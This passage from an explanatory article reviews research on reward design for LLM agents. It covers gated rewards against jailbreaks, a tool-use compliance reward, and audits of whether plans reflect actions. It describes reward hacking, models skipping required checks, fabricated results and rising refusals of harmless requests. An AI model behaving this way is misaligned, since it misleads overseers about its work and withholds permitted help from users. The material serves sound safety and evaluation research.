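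In the paper's headline comparison, successful attacks fell from 24.0 percent with the added-up reward to 11.6 percent with the gate, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 11.0 to 2.0 percent. The untrained model refused only 1.0 percent of harmless requests, but most jailbreaks succeeded against it. The leakage figures are too small to support much of a conclusion, since 1.0 percent of 300 prompts is three cases and 0.4 percent is about one.

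Requiring a plan did not help by itself. When the rewards were added up, the model that wrote plans resisted fewer attacks than the one trained on answers alone. Resistance improved with the gate, and both plan-writing models had the same data, starting point and reward components. The size of the gated rewards also mattered. When Jampani and colleagues reduced them to 1, −0.25 and −1, 24.6 percent of jailbreaks succeeded, no better than with the added-up reward. In the five other settings they tried, including the default, between 11.6 and 12.9 percent succeeded.

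The gated results average three training runs, but each comparison model had only one run. The significance tests treat the baseline's result as a fixed number, so they leave out any variation between baseline runs. In single runs with two larger models, the gate gave similar results, with 10.2 and 8.7 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeding.

About one output in six still had no valid plan, leaving auditors without a record in those cases. Constrained decoding could largely prevent this.

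These results all concern single-turn safety decisions. The model chooses one of three actions in its plan and calls no tools, and every prompt comes with a correct label. A plan for using tools, by contrast, can have many correct versions and depends on results the tools return later. An airline could build a similar gate by rewarding a completed cancellation only if the plan passes a policy verifier and the trace follows the plan, but Jampani and colleagues' results don't show how well that would work.

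### Training on the AgentLTL score

Elkoussy and Perez did train a model on tool use, with their compliance score as half of the reward. The total is

R = 0.5 C + 0.25 Y + 0.25 e⁻ᵈ

where C is the compliance score and Y is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. The distance d counts the edits that would turn the model's trace into the reference trace. A missing, added or different call costs 1, and a correct call with wrong arguments costs 0.5.

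The reward can rank errors in an order that the developer didn't intend, because good performance on one part can make up for poor performance on another. With the airline's weights from the earlier example, skipping the flown check gives C = 0.6, and refunding $310 instead of $240 gives C = 0.8. An agent that skips the flown check but otherwise makes the right calls and reports the right refund has d = 1, so its reward is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.64. An agent that makes every check and then refunds $310 has d = 0.5 and a wrong final answer, so its reward is 0.40 + 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.58. If those two runs made up a group, GRPO would reinforce skipping the check. A gate is therefore safer than a weight for rules that the agent must never break.

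Elkoussy and Perez trained a single model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 examples built from 15 simplified procedures with three to seven calls each. The model went through the examples once, making 16 attempts at each. The researchers then tested it on tasks it had not seen.

| Test | Tasks | Correct answers, before → after | Compliance, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedures, new values | 83 | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.564 → 0.850 |
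| Same procedures, some with extra calls | 100 | 12.0% → 46.0% | 0.619 → 0.769 |
| Unseen procedures | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Unseen tool names | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

The gain with unseen tool names is good evidence that the model didn't simply memorise which name follows which. The evidence from unseen procedures is weaker, because there are only two of them and few tasks. Accuracy rose from 7.7 to 46.2 percent, or from 3 correct tasks to 18 out of 39, and the second figure has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The two procedures also consist of loops and branches, which the training examples contained in other arrangements.

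Elkoussy and Perez consider another result their strongest evidence of transferable skill. One procedure in the full benchmark, which explores a branching network of items, uses tools and a structure that did not appear in training. The share of correct answers on this procedure rose from 13.3 to 46.7 percent. The result covers only one procedure out of twelve, however, and all the tools perform simple arithmetic.

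On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the original model often repeated calls without making progress. In the four smaller tests, the number of calls hardly changed, so the improvement there came from better calls.

The model still produced no correct answers on one procedure, which combines nested loops with branching. Elkoussy and Perez explain that the reward gives no direction if the model can't produce even a partly correct trace. GRPO computes advantages from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so a group of equally poor attempts provides no training signal. The training set also left out this combination, and training on shorter loops and branches was not enough for the model to learn it. Elkoussy and Perez suggest rewarding progress on parts of the procedure.

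The evaluation compares the model before and after training with the whole reward, so it doesn't show how much the compliance score contributed. Training on correct answers alone might have produced some of the same gains, since the answers in these tasks depend on following the procedure.

### Shortcuts that satisfy a verifier

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The training results above include some mild cases, in which a model neglected what the reward did not measure.

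When Hu and Wu deliberately removed the reward for required keys, the model still wrote valid JSON 90.5 percent of the time, but the share of outputs with the complete structure fell from 89.7 to 45.6 percent. In Jampani and colleagues' experiment, training on answers alone cut successful jailbreaks from 26.7 to 20.5 percent. The model would have seemed safer to someone who looked only at the attacks, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.0 to 15.6 percent.

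A developer can look for such shortcuts before training by writing the simplest output that could pass, such as an empty plan, a refusal or a copy of the customer's message, and scoring it with the reward. If it scores close to a good run, the reward needs another condition. For example, the grounding rule that Elkoussy and Perez tested passes any refusal. If a developer used it as a reward, GRPO would make refusals more common wherever the model's real answers sometimes failed.

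Training could also change how often a model fabricates tool results, but the published scores don't show whether it does. Elkoussy and Perez report compliance, correct answers and the number of calls. Hu and Wu report a "hallucination" rate that fell from 14.1 to 1.5 percent, but it counts invented field names, not invented values. Developers should therefore measure skipped calls, ignored results and fabricated values before and after training. They should include tasks where no tool can supply the answer, because a model that has learned to always complete the form may do so even then.

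### Whether a trained plan is weaker evidence

Training on a plan's verifier makes good plans more common, but it may also make a good plan less informative about why the model acted. Suppose a model writes a correct threat label in 80 percent of the cases where it has in fact recognised an attack, and in 20 percent of the cases where it refuses for some other reason. A correct label is then four times as likely in the first situation as in the second. If training raises these rates to 99 and 90 percent, the ratio falls to 1.1, and the label tells an auditor almost nothing about whether the model recognised the attack. (The percentages are invented, since nobody can observe directly what a model has recognised.)

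The objection applies to inferences about the model's reasons, but much of an audit doesn't depend on such inferences. If a verifier proves that every path in a cancellation plan includes the flown check, the proof holds whether the model wrote the plan because it understood the policy or out of a habit that training rewarded. The monitor can then compare each call with the plan. Jampani and colleagues describe a simple version of this comparison for their own system, in which software replaces the answer with a standard refusal if the plan contains `refuse` but the answer complies with the request. A plan to refuse then limits what the user receives even if it didn't influence the model.

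Agreement between plan and action is weaker evidence about the model itself. Agreement rose from 65.2 percent when rewards were added up to 80.1 percent under the gated reward. The higher rate could mean that the plan guides the answer, or that the wording of the request triggers a refusal and the model then writes a plan and an answer that both fit. The program that measured agreement also uses the same phrase-matching rules as the reward, so the model had been trained to satisfy the test. Jampani and colleagues do not claim that the plan reflects the model's internal process.

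Held-out tests address part of the objection. In both experiments, tests on new prompts and procedures showed that the behaviour extended beyond the training examples. However, new tasks scored by the old verifier can't expose a shortcut that the verifier wrongly accepts, so the developer also has to keep some checks out of the reward. For example, an airline could train on the order and parameters of calls and reserve the comparison with its reservation database for audits. If the training score rises while the share of runs that leave the database correct stays flat, the model has learned to satisfy the reward without doing the job better. The reserved check loses its value once the developer starts using it to choose between training runs, so a long project needs a new one periodically.

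A developer can test whether the plan influences the action by editing a finished plan. For example, the developer can change the condition "Hours-Diff is at most 24" to "at most 12" in the plan for RES123, then let the model continue from the edited version in a test environment where `Hours-Diff` returns 20. The harness should not enforce the plan during this test, because that would hide the model's own choice. If the model cancels in most trials with the original plan but declines to cancel in most trials with the edited one, the plan affects what it does. If it cancels equally often with both versions, the condition had no measurable effect on the decision.
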